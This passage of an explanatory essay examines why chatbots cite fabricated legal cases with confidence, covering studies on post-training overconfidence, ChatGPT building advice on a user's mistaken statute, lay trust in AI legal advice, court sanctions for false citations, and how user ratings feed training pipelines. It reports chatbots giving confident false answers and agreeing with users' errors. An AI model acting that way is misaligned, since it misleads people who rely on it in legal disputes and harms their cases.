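Post-training accounts for much of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the calibration error of the models' internal probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in calibration error remained when the researchers removed the chat format.

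In one stage of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they would choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores, the chatbot will learn to use it.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. One copy carried a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also compared two pairs of chat models, in which one model had preference training and the other did not, by asking how confident they were in their answers to common-sense questions. The models with preference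 training gave mostly high scores, while the others gave a wide spread.

Human raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters also showed no preference for added certainty but tended to reject hedged answers. Training on such judgements rewards a chatbot for leaving out a phrase like "I could not confirm this case" and giving only the citation, which a reader will take as certain.

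Experiments from 2026 mostly suggest that preference training makes a model worse at judging when it is wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on correct answers kept its confidence well matched to its accuracy, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning (adjusting a model towards whatever earns a high score) made the match worse. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before preference training and about 45% afterwards, though it had become more accurate.

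Human raters cannot be the only cause. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that overconfidence also grew when the training reward depended on answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that developers train for what they measure, which is generally accuracy and not calibration. Most of these experiments used small, openly available models and non-legal questions, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in ChatGPT.

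Asking the model for a confidence figure helps in some settings. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for several models with preference training, the stated figure was often better calibrated than the internal probabilities, and that it improved further if the model first listed several possible answers. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to an answer shown as their own reply than to the same answer shown in the user's message. The difference was 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. This is another reason why asking ChatGPT about its own cases, as the lawyer in *Mata* did, is a poor check.

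Preference training does not have to have this effect. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, one of which changes the reward for an answer according to its stated confidence *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

corrected reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − recent average reward) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence figure. An answer that scores 1 below the average loses 0.8 if the chatbot stated 90% confidence and gains 0.8 if it stated 10%. The chatbot learns to state high confidence only in its better answers. The other correction retrains the reward model to give bad answers higher scores when they state low confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, it reduced one model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.73. But neither correction checks the answer against the facts. If a persuasive account of a fabricated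 case gets an above-average score, the formula will reward the chatbot for stating high confidence in it.

### How a chatbot builds on the user's mistake

A person without legal training may get the law wrong when asking a question. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT's and British lawyers' answers to the same questions, and one pair of answers shows what can happen after such a mistake.

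The question came from someone whose father had a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". He had got stuck at a speed bump and blocked the road, then run away from an angry driver before the police came. Britain has no statute of that name, but ChatGPT replied that section 5(1)(a) makes it an offence to obstruct the road unnecessarily, which fitted the user's account of a blocked road. It then built a defence on this version of the law. It said the father had fled because he was afraid, so he should collect witness statements and camera footage, and a solicitor could argue that he had been responding to danger.

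The lawyer said he presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order covering a particular road. The maximum fine is £1,000, and the angry driver might be a reason for a lower penalty. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT had prepared the father to answer a different charge from the one he faced.

Preference training may encourage this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* notes that such training can make models agree with users more and adjust their confidence to fit what the user believes. Dahl and colleagues see the same tendency in their tests with non-existent dissents and overrulings. They point out that someone new to a subject is often unsure of the question as well as the answer, and may not suspect that the question is mistaken. Nippon Life says Graciela Dela Torre asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit"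 her, a question that invited agreement in a similar way. Developers can't solve the problem by making a model challenge everything users say, because it will then contradict users who are right, as Llama 2 did.

It is less clear that learning to agree makes a model's confidence figures much worse. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a small model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. After a standard statistical correction, the model's calibration error was 0.042, slightly higher than the 0.037 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

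### How lay people rate AI advice against a lawyer's

The traffic question was one of 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law that Schneiders and colleagues used. Each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. All participants lived in the UK and came from an online recruitment site.

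| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, author hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, author hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the specialist lawyers' when they didn't know who had written it. The difference was statistically significant, and it held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. It was too small to be significant when participants were told who wrote the advice. For someone relying on a chatbot, the more important result may be that ChatGPT's average ratings were all above 7 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement, at least as high as the lawyers' ratings.

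In a third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. People can therefore tell AI advice from a lawyer's slightly better than chance, but not reliably.

Schneiders and colleagues can't say why participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to the lawyers'. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but harder to read, and participants may have taken difficult language for expertise. Lawyers also tend to hedge, partly because a client can sue them for negligence. The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was correct, and participants were rating answers in a paid online study, without their own home or money at stake. Only three lawyers wrote answers, one of them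 an author of the study, and their answers were much shorter than a client would normally get.

One pair of answers shows the difficulty the participants faced. Asked about a council's objections to a metal fence, ChatGPT advised complying and cited two sections of planning law. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the council can control its colour or material only in special places such as conservation areas. Someone without legal training has little more than the wording to judge the two answers by.

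### Whether people check, and whether disclaimers help

Accounts of real disputes suggest that many people act on the wording of an AI's answer alone. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% described checking the output independently, and some of those had just compared it with another chatbot's. In a separate count, 19.6% had asked other Reddit users before acting. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, so the true share who checked is probably higher. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit are also not typical of everyone who asks a chatbot for legal help.

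The posts help explain why people trust writing that sounds like a lawyer's. Some users found that a letter in that style made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord reportedly waived a fee within minutes. Sounding right may be enough for a letter like that, but a judge or an opposing lawyer may look up the cases cited in a court filing.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports relatively high trust in information from AI, including on legal matters, with higher trust among regular users. The survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them use them more. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), however, some respondents said they would never rely on AI in a legal dispute.

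Developers warn users about errors; in August 2024 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Schneiders and colleagues doubt that such warnings are enough, since people rarely read websites' legal terms, though a single line on the screen is easier to notice. Their first experiment gives some support for this doubt, as participants who knew that an AI had written the advice were no less willing to act on it than those who didn't know. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that 81.6% knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, but 52.6% checked AI output only "sometimes".

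Other findings suggest warnings can work. Schneiders and colleagues cite an experiment by Mink and colleagues in which warnings lowered people's trust in artificially generated LinkedIn profiles. They also cite one by Reis and colleagues in which people rated medical advice as less reliable if they believed AI was involved. Among the Indian students, those who had come across fabricated cases several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Experience may have made them careful, but students who check more will also find more fabricated cases.

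None of these studies tested whether people who see a disclaimer next to legal advice then look up the cases, so its effect on that decision is uncertain. A general disclaimer appears under real and fabricated cases alike, so, like a chatbot that gives every citation 65% confidence, it doesn't help readers tell them apart. At best, it persuades readers to check every case. A hedge on only the doubtful citation would show readers which one to check, but preference training discourages hedges.

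## What happens to people who rely on a fabricated case

Someone who files a court paper without checking its citations leaves the other side or the judge to check them. If a cited case turns out not to exist, the judge may say so in a written decision, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, adds to his online database. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 such decisions on 29 December 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, more than three times as many, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

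### What the database counts

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. An entry can record a penalty, a warning or an order to explain, and some litigants appear more than once, so the total is not a count of sanctions or of people.

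The database misses false citations that no judge wrote about, and it covers some countries better than others. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. Law360 Canada describes a keyword search that found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Those decisions flagged at least 211 non-existent cases, and in 82 of the decisions the court found or presumed that AI had produced the fake cases. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 cases by 28 October 2026, some confirmed and some only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

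The worldwide count for 2026 fell each quarter, from 462 decisions in the first to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but the fall may be smaller than it looks because he is still finding older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker, evidently the same one, with 2,203 entries in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 in the last days of 2025. About a quarter of the earlier decisions were therefore added after the year ended. If he finds late decisions from the summer of 2026 at a similar rate, the third quarter could end up close to the first. Some of the fall may also be due to judges no longer writing about an error that has stopped surprising them.

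About three in five American entries in Charlotin's database concern self-represented litigants. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 885 out of 1,492, or 59%. The company LawDistrict arrived at 60%, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. A year earlier, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn reported 160 cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers, which puts the self-represented share at 58%. The share has hardly changed while the total has grown several times over. All three counts use Charlotin's data, so they share whatever gaps it has.

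These entries are few compared with the number of people who sue without a lawyer. Legal Reader gives 526 American decisions for 2025, and Vaquill AI attributes 207 of that year's to lawyers, which leaves roughly 320. Even if all of them came from federal courts, they would be less than 1% of the 41,490 federal suits that self-represented people filed in fiscal year 2025. The real share of suits with a false citation is probably higher, because a judge can often dispose of a case without looking up what the plaintiff cited, for example by dismissing it for lack of jurisdiction.

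### Warnings, fines and struck filings

Most self-represented people whose false citations a judge notices receive a warning or less. The table sorts the 29 decisions about such people that Charlotin lists for 20 to 29 May 2026. Most of the decisions are American, and the rest are Canadian.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Warning | 10 |
| No consequence recorded | 8 |
| Admonishment | 4 |
| Court treated the citation as unverified | 1 |
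| Fine or order to pay costs (US$100, US$1,000 and C$100) | 3 |
| Filing struck, wholly or in part | 2 |
| Ban on filing without a lawyer | 1 |

The ten-day sample is small, but other reports also describe lenient judges. In early 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented Americans in Charlotin's database whom courts had ordered to pay money since mid-2023. New York state judges dealt with false citations in at least 13 cases over about a year, six of them involving self-represented people. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that the judges were not imposing big fines on the non-lawyers.

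The heavier penalties often follow an earlier warning. In *Obi v. Cook County*, Virginia Kendall, a federal judge in Illinois, fined a self-represented plaintiff $5,000 under Rule 11. *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the main passages of the ruling. An earlier brief of Obi's had contained at least 17 false cases, quotations and statements, and Kendall had let her off. Her next motion contained 13 more. Kendall also struck that motion, without considering Obi's argument, because it exceeded the court's 15-page limit and lacked a table of contents. She wrote that she would normally have overlooked these faults for someone without a lawyer, but that the repeated false citations ruled that out.

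Losing the filing can matter more than the money. In the Colorado tax case *Miller*, a magistrate judge, who assists the main judge, had recommended dismissing the serviceman's claims. A party can file objections to have the main judge review such a recommendation afresh. Judge Wang struck the objections that contained misstatements and inaccurate citations, and would not let Miller file corrected ones. The National Law Review points out that she did so on her own initiative, without any request from the state. Miller had until 21 October 2026 to argue against a further sanction.

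On 21 May 2026 the Federal Court of Canada struck Maryia Sinkova's memorandum, her written argument against the immigration minister, and had it removed from the court record. Charlotin counts six fabricated cases in the memorandum, but his entry does not include the outcome of her application. Immigration applicants have more to lose than most civil litigants, and striking the memorandum removed her real arguments along with the fabricated cases.

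A court can also bar someone from filing without a lawyer. In *Gouldy v. Chiasson*, a Florida appeals court ordered a woman who had sued a lawyer over a probate dispute to explain why it should not impose such a ban on her. Her brief cited one non-existent case and attributed invented quotations to several real ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings*. The court had reasons besides AI, since it found her whole suit frivolous and she had already received two warnings about frivolous filings. In *Avery v. Beauzil*, decided on 27 May 2026, another litigant in a Florida appeals court received such a ban. People under a ban can still file through a lawyer, but those who can't afford one have almost no way to file.

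Litigants cannot easily predict which of these responses they will get. *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes three state appeals in which self-represented people filed documents containing AI errors. One court dismissed the action, another awarded thousands of dollars in attorney fees, and the third only gave a warning. Differences in the facts may well explain part of this variation. But even repeating the error does not always bring a penalty. Charlotin's list records the outcome for the plaintiff in *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* as "Warning (again)".

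### How much the false citation changed

Obi, Miller and Gouldy were all losing before anyone examined their citations, so the loss of their suits can't be blamed on the chatbot. Obi was asking the court to reconsider a judgment dismissing her complaint, and Miller was objecting to a recommendation against him. The Florida court found that Gouldy had failed to raise some of her fifteen issues at trial, had briefed others inadequately, and that the rest had no merit.

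Most self-represented plaintiffs lose with or without AI. A University of Chicago Law School study, cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, found that they lost 96% of the time in federal district courts from 1998 to 2017. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports newer figures from Shah and Levy, which show a win rate below 1% both before and after AI arrived. The win rates probably differ because one covers only cases that reached a judgment and the other covers all cases.

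The harm that a false citation does to the person who files it has two parts:

harm = penalty + (chance of winning with a sound filing − chance after the false one) × value of the claim

If a false citation destroys a $50,000 claim that had a 4% chance of success, the expected loss is $2,000, which is less than a $5,000 fine. If the claim had a 40% chance, the expected loss is $20,000, far more than most fines. Court decisions usually show only the penalty. A judge who strikes a brief does not have to say whether a real precedent would have supported the same argument, so the cases in which a false citation did the most damage may look no different from the hopeless ones.

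Comparing large numbers of cases reveals a little more. Cohen-Sasson compared how lawsuits ended when freely drafted complaints had traits of AI prose and when they did not.

| Suits that had ended | AI traits | No AI traits |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment clearly favoured one side | 6.4% of 47 | 8.4% of 333 |

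The first two differences are statistically significant. The third is based on about three wins in one group and 28 in the other, too few to show any difference.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations and formal polish without improving the underlying claim. Chatbots may also lead people to file weaker claims that they would once have dropped, in which case complaints with AI traits would fail more often even if AI had improved each one. Timing could also explain part of the gap. The share of complaints with AI traits rose through 2025, so those complaints are newer on average, and if a recent suit has already ended, a judge likely threw it out quickly. Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the cited cases exist, so his results cannot show how many suits failed because of a false citation. Complaints mainly set out facts, so invented precedents probably do more damage later, in the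 written arguments about whether the suit may proceed.

### People harmed by someone else's reliance

Fake citations can harm clients who never saw them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal by a man who had lost a mortgage foreclosure case. His lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. After the lender's lawyer pointed this out, the man's lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases in the same reply. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, and the court upheld every order against the man. He had defaulted on the loan, so a careful lawyer might have lost too, but he did not get the careful argument that clients hire lawyers to make.

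Penalizing a lawyer can also harm the client. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, an Alabama case unrelated to the Colorado one, a federal court removed a lawyer from the case and barred the lawyer from that court for six months over four false quotations. The client then had to find another lawyer or continue without one.

Pfefferkorn studied which lawyers courts catch submitting false citations. She read the orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. Only 34 orders named the AI tool, and 18 of these involved ChatGPT.

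The 90% figure for small practices does not mean that their lawyers are nine times as careless as others. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she had no count of how much each kind of firm uses AI. Large firms can also assign a junior lawyer to check citations before filing, so their mistakes may never reach a judge. The pattern still matters for clients, because people with modest means are more likely to hire a solo lawyer than a firm of a thousand. Her sample includes criminal prosecutions and cases about ending parental rights. One family lawyer drew criticism in four cases within 30 days.

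Opponents pay to find out that a cited case does not exist. Confirming a real case may take a minute, but someone who finds nothing at the cited page has to search under other names, courts and dates before telling a judge that the other side invented the case. Liu and colleagues argue that this work is growing now that chatbots cite more cases, and less familiar ones. Each side in an American lawsuit normally bears its own legal costs, but judges increasingly make an exception for fake citations. Bloomberg Law reports that a law firm and one of its partners in Illinois had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered fake citations, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* mentions a Florida award of more than $85,000. The largest amount Vaquill AI found in an American case involving a lawyer was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The median was $3,000,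 and these amounts mix fines with repaid costs.

Opponents of self-represented people are less likely to get their money back. The one costs order in the May sample was for C$100, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. When a judge is lenient towards a litigant who did not know better, an opponent who did nothing wrong is left to pay. That opponent may be a neighbour or a small landlord as easily as a bank.

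Courts also lose time, and other litigants wait longer as a result. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who has one of the busiest dockets in the country in Laredo, Texas, received a brief whose only real case was one the other side had already cited. She wrote that the court had scant resources to track down false citations, let alone read the growing case law about them. In New York, Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst complained that five fake cases had made him research lawyers' misconduct when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure. The Florida judges in *Gouldy* explained that courts cannot simply skip such filings because they must examine the issues the parties raise, and a readable AI draft may contain a real issue among the fake citations.

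If nobody catches a fabricated citation, it can end up in the ruling. On 28 May 2026 a California appeals court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras* and sent the case back. According to Charlotin's entry, both a lawyer and the judge had relied on a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal rule, both hallucinated. The side that had won lost its judgment, and both sides faced more litigation. Trial judges elsewhere have made similar errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Correcting such a ruling takes the money and persistence to appeal, and a losing party who can't afford an appeal has no other easy way to undo it.

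### Harm that leaves no court record

Charlotin's database covers only disputes that have reached a judge, but many people ask a chatbot what to do long before that. Suppose a dismissed worker has 180 days to file a complaint, and a chatbot tells her a court has extended the limit to a year, citing a decision that does not exist. She waits eight months, then learns from a lawyer that she is too late. No judge ever reads the citation, and she may not find out that the case was invented.

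A user might also make the opposite mistake and give up a good claim because a chatbot cited a fabricated case against it. This is even harder to observe, because an opponent has every reason to look up a case cited against them in court, but nobody looks up the one that persuaded a tenant not to sue. Other people settle for too little, or turn down a fair offer because they think precedent is on their side. If Nippon Life's account is right, Graciela Dela Torre's decision to dismiss her lawyers was a step of this kind that did end up in court.

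A fabricated case can also harm someone who receives the advice second-hand. If a landlord pays after getting a lawyerly letter like those in the Reddit study by Owens and colleagues, and the case it cites does not exist, the landlord has lost money because of a fabrication and has no reason to tell anyone.

The evidence here is mainly expert opinion. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when a lay person asks a legal question, the most worrying and probably most likely outcome is that the model builds its answer on the person's mistaken idea of the law, as ChatGPT did with the traffic ticket. Joseph Raetzer, a lawyer who reviews content for LawDistrict, sees self-represented people bring AI-drafted papers to insurance disputes, where policies set tight deadlines. "Miss a notice requirement or cite the wrong state regulation, and the case collapses," he says in *Clean Look,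 Costly Flaws*, an article on the commercial insurance site Insurify. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns of arguments that cite only real cases but still "quietly hurt the client."

None of these sources counts the people affected. The number is probably large, because courts see only a small part of legal problems and most people in the Reddit study did not mention checking what they were told. But a wrong answer does not always lead to a loss. Some people ask and then do nothing, and others would have missed the same deadline without asking anyone. The unrecorded harm could be much larger than the recorded harm, but no available figure allows an estimate.

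### Whether people do better with AI than without it

The same lack of records also hides the people chatbots have helped. A tenant who learns of a deadline in time and keeps her home never appears in a list of hallucinations. FindLaw notes that before chatbots, many people might have given up their claims regardless of merit. Charlotin, who collects these errors, told Bloomberg Law that AI has improved access to justice and that the benefit is worth the false citations. Pfefferkorn, working from the same data, calls it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many people who represent themselves.

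Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, said that self-represented people now file better pleadings and some better-informed replies to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. In the same remarks, she recalled a brief that had seemed to make sense until she found that it cited non-existent cases. Professor Perlin points out in Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* that AI can also help people follow a court's timetable. Perlin compares chatbots to the form books that litigants have long copied from, except that a chatbot can be convincing and wrong.

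Cohen-Sasson argues for access on the grounds that being heard has value in itself, because even a person whose suit a judge dismisses has taken part in the legal system, and that if many more people sue while the success rate stays the same, more of them succeed. Shah and Levy's figures allow a rough calculation of the second effect, which applies the percentages from before AI to the average number of self-represented federal suits from 2005 to 2022, and the percentages from after AI to the number in 2025.

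| | About 23,000 suits a year | 41,490 suits in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 60%, or 13,800 | 63%, or 26,100 | 12,300 |
| Settled | 20%, or 4,600 | 23%, or 9,500 | 4,900 |
| Won | under 1%, or fewer than 230 | under 1%, or fewer than 415 | fewer than 185, if the rate stayed the same |

On these assumptions, there would be nearly 5,000 more settlements a year, and about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. A settlement usually gives the plaintiff something, so counting only courtroom wins may understate how useful AI is. But the calculation has large gaps. Many suits from 2025 are still pending, AI did not cause the whole increase, and the figures do not show what the settlements were worth. Some defendants may have settled only because it was cheaper than answering a long AI-drafted complaint. Defendants in the additional dismissed suits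 may have needed lawyers.

The gain also depends on what people would have done otherwise. Filing a valid claim that they would have dropped can leave people better off, with only the effort and the risk of a penalty to set against the gain, but those who would have hired a lawyer may be worse off. Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign that AI is replacing lawyers in federal court. Suits with a lawyer fell by 3.2% after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 31,654 a quarter to 30,637, but rose in civil rights cases. He also found that 79.4% of the plaintiffs whose complaints showed AI traits appeared in his data for the first time, compared with 70.2% of the others, which suggests that AI brings in new people as well as helping habitual litigants file more. But people without a chatbot could usually still get help from court forms, templates and law libraries, which don't make up precedents.

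None of these studies gave AI help to some litigants and withheld it from others with similar claims, so it remains unproven whether the average user benefits. The comparison is also between current AI and no AI, but much of the benefit does not depend on the citations. For example, a chatbot can help someone describe what happened without citing any cases. A litigant who used it that way, and left out every precedent they had not looked up, would keep most of the drafting help and avoid nearly all of the penalties described here.

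## What a thumbs-down does inside a developer's training process

Suppose a tenant cites an invented case, pays a $500 fine, then reopens the old chat and clicks thumbs-down on the answer. Few users will give the developer better feedback on a fabricated case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published part of how such a click can change a model.

### From the click to a new model

When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also keeps the whole conversation when a consumer rates an answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for business customers, the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and does not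 combine it with the user's other chats. This protects privacy, but it also means that the rated data won't include a second chat in which the user asks how to answer a judge's order.

The fullest account of the later steps comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company trained 15 versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are for entertainment and company, not legal advice, and other developers may do things differently. Meta's process ran roughly as follows:

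1. Meta logs conversations and filters them for privacy and safety.
2. A program removes prompts that closely resemble one another and adjusts the mix of languages, topics and characters.
3. Paid annotators read a conversation and rank two possible replies, or rewrite a poor one.
4. Meta trains a reward model on the rankings. It also trains smaller models to predict what users will do, such as click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or carry on chatting within ten minutes.
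5. The chatbot writes several replies to each selected prompt. The highest-scoring reply becomes a training example if its score is above a set threshold.
6. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high scores more likely.
7. In an A/B test, Meta gives the new version to a random group of users for a week and compares them with a group that has the old one.

The tenant's conversation could be removed early in a process like this, because a filter for identifying details may well reject a chat that contains a landlord's name and address. If the conversation is kept, the rating becomes one of many examples used to train a program that predicts ratings. Meta tried models that predict five kinds of user reaction, including a thumbs-down, but ended up using only the ones for a thumbs-up and a continued chat to select training examples.

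OpenAI's process is broadly similar. The company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first trains a model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The account leaves out how much weight each signal has, how many ratings survive filtering, and whether anyone checks the law when a user complains about a legal answer.

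### The preference formula

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answers A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In training, the developer adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this quantity over all comparisons:

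loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Each comparison pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model already gave to the annotator's choice. The force is 0.12 if that probability was 88%, and 0.88 if it was 12%. It depends only on P, not on how much harm an answer did, so a comparison involving a fabricated case that led to someone losing their home counts the same as one involving a bad recipe if P is the same.

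Developers can make training account for harm in other ways. They can weight serious errors more heavily in the loss, but then somebody has to identify those errors. They can also add a separate reward for safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the chatbot Meta AI that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. But the safety model learned from prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which are very different from a tenant's sincere question about eviction law.

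A user who gives a thumbs-down also marks one answer without seeing another, but the lack of a comparison matters little. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair with a good or bad mark, and trained a reward model on the marks. It ranked answers only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. The greater problem is that ratings contain little information about fabricated cases.

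### Where news of a false case gets lost

Most users who rate an answer do so before they could know that a case in it is false. Han and colleagues studied "Love" reactions, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a message, and found that people often gave them to factual answers they perceived as correct. A fabricated case with a plausible name and citation can also look correct. Most posters in the Reddit study of AI legal help did not mention checking.

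Users rarely react to an answer. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a Love reaction, so at that rate a thousand answers with fabricated cases would receive about one. People may use thumbs more or less often than Love reactions, and OpenAI's accounts don't include a figure for ChatGPT.

Courts respond much too slowly for the developers' tests. In *Mata*, the fine came just over 16 weeks after the brief with the false cases. Meta's A/B tests lasted a week, and OpenAI watched its April 2025 update for two days before deciding that something was wrong. Meta released eight new versions of its characters in about nine months, so it could release and replace three or four of them in 16 weeks.

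Late feedback is also less useful for training. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the first model, by Meta's own measure. A developer that wants the most effective training data therefore has a reason to leave out old chats, which are the ones that news from a court would be about.

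Even when a judge exposes a fabricated case, the ruling doesn't identify the conversation that produced it. Most of the American orders that Pfefferkorn read did not even name the AI tool. A developer could search its logs for the invented case name, but none of the three companies describes doing so.

By then the user may already have rated the answer highly. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip the thumbs-up while a chatbot is asking clarifying questions, then give it to the final, concrete answer. As a result, the models that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions. A careful lawyer would begin with such questions, asking which state the tenant lives in and when the notice arrived. The companies do not explain what happens to an earlier thumbs-up if the user returns months later to give a thumbs-down.

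A late thumbs-down is also hard to interpret. The tenant's chat may contain ten answers, and the false case may appear in the fourth. Han and colleagues point out that a rating given at the end of a long conversation may reflect the last reply, an earlier one or something the user wrote. Unless the tenant adds a comment, the developer can't tell from the rating whether she objected to the law, the tone or the length.

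### An example with 1,000 answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a case that supports their argument. It cites a real, suitable case in 700 answers and a fabricated one in 200. In the other 100, it says it can't find a suitable case.

Users can't tell the real cases from the fabricated ones, so both get a thumbs-up from 4% of users and a thumbs-down from 1%. The admission gets a thumbs-up from 1% and a thumbs-down from 6%. Forty of the fabricated cases end up in court filings, and judges or opponents expose 20 of them. One of the 20 users who filed those cases later adds a thumbs-down.

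| Answer | Number | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Good ratings as a share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 700 | 28 | 7 | 80% |
| Fabricated case | 200 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| "I can't find one" | 100 | 1 | 6 | 14% |

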